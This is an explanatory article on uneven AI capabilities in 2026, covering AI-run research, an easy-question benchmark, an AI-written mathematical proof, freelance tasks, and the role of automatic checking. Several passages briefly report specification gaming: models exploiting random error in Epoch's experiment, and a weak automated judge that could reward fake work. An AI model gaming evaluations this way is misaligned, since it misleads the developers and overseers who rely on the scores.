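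However, a larger study had similar results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that spent 12 weeks choosing hypotheses, running experiments and publishing a study each. Humans chose only the broad themes. In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' studies did better on rigour and clarity but worse on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

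### Easy questions, asked more than once

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that people find easy, covering 20 basic abilities. In one example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model must look at a photograph of a neon sign and list the colour of the third letter of each word. Kelly and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right on every repeated try and every close variant.

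A small chance of error on each attempt could produce this drop. If a model had a 3% chance of error on every attempt, whatever the question, it would get five attempts in a row right 0.97<sup>5</sup> = 86% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which makes the drop smaller for a given number of attempts. A fair comparison would hold people to the same rule, since they also make mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

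For someone deciding what to delegate, 86% is still the more useful figure. If a system reads invoices correctly 97% of the time, a person still needs to check every invoice, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will misread. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst.

These questions involve familiar tasks, so novelty doesn't explain the errors. The errors still matter for tests of out-of-domain ability, because a model that fails an unfamiliar puzzle with a picture may have understood the puzzle but misread the picture. Google says leading models have improved a great deal on the exam in six months, and it is asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. ARC Prize also looks for new gaps as old ones close.

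### New theorems

AI results in mathematics from the same year look far stronger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which each link has a rule for how the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. It says that even if some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny share of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

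The proof settles the limits of many practical calculations. For example, a method from the 1990s divides the points of a network into two groups and is guaranteed to cut about 87.8% as many links as the best possible division. Because the conjecture is now a theorem, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports the opinion of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

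The construction was new to mathematics, so it could not have been in the training data. That is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only rearrange what they have read.

But proving theorems was not a new kind of task for the system. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, explains that formal mathematics suits AI well because machines can generate unlimited practice problems, software can check proofs almost perfectly, and neither step has to wait for people or the physical world. AI has probably practised few subjects more. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that the system can invent, but only weak evidence that its ability transfers to unfamiliar kinds of work.

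Skill at mathematics or chess is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person, so a machine's other abilities have to be tested separately. These tests may seem unfair, since nobody asks a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture to learn plumbing as well, but the freelance results suggest it would be rash to assume how a machine will do on them.

### Why the results differ so much

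thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Much of this unevenness in ability depends on whether a computer can check the result, how long the work takes, how much a system has to see or hear, and how familiar the subject is.

| Task | Can a computer check the result? | Seeing and hearing | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
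| Proving a theorem | Yes, reliably | Almost none | Famous conjectures proved |
| Inventing a training method | Yes, but slowly and with random error | Almost none | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Research on an open-ended question | No | Little | Two papers, both rejected |
| Freelance projects | Not yet | Often a lot | 41.3% as good as a professional's |
| Easy everyday questions | Yes | Often a lot | 86% when answers must be consistent |

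Automatic checking helps during training because developers can reward a model for correct answers without paying people to read them. It also helps during the work itself, because an agent can see that an attempt failed and try something else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and its performance on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

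Some of the best evidence for this gap is the rejected research in the table. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could neither remember the answers nor look them up. The agents had six days and a budget of $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They could read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments, but they couldn't tell which ideas deserved more time. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing direction. The people who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

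Those reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the work either, and both agents used less than half their budgets.

A check also has to be quick and reliable. Epoch's experiment had a numerical score, yet Claude Fable 5 got 2% in it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible, in which the same model made real improvements to an existing record solution. One training run takes seconds, so an agent can test many ideas, and the testers ran each finished solution 200 times to average out luck. Each test in Epoch's experiment took far longer, and the models found it easier to exploit the random error than to make improvements large enough to stand out from it.

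The automated judge for freelance work shows the risk of weaker checks, because a developer who trained a model to satisfy that judge would reward the model for fake bathrooms.

Length matters less consistently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. These findings are compatible. Among similar tasks, longer ones give an agent more chances to go wrong, but freelance projects differ in so many other ways that length has little visible effect. For example, models fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a professional, but finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Even in OpenAI's figures, the kind of work makes more difference than the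 length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam to errors of perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. A model that has misread the colour of a letter can't correct the mistake by thinking for longer. Poor perception also explains why a model can prove a theorem but fail to playtest a video game, another of the freelance jobs that the Center for AI Safety lists as out of reach.

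Familiarity is the hardest of the four to isolate. In Epoch's experiment, the model with the highest score had probably read the answer. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar trial without internet access and found that the winning methods all resembled ones already in the literature. Familiar subjects are also often ones where answers can be checked, because a developer who can grade answers automatically can produce unlimited practice material. Mathematics and programming are both familiar and checkable, so we can't tell which advantage explains a model's success there.

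ARC-AGI-3 came closer to separating the effect of easy checking from the effect of familiarity. A computer scores the games instantly, but every leading model was below 1% in March 2026, when the games were new. Easy checking didn't help the models with a kind of task they hadn't seen. The near-perfect scores that autumn could reflect either practice on similar games or better learning.
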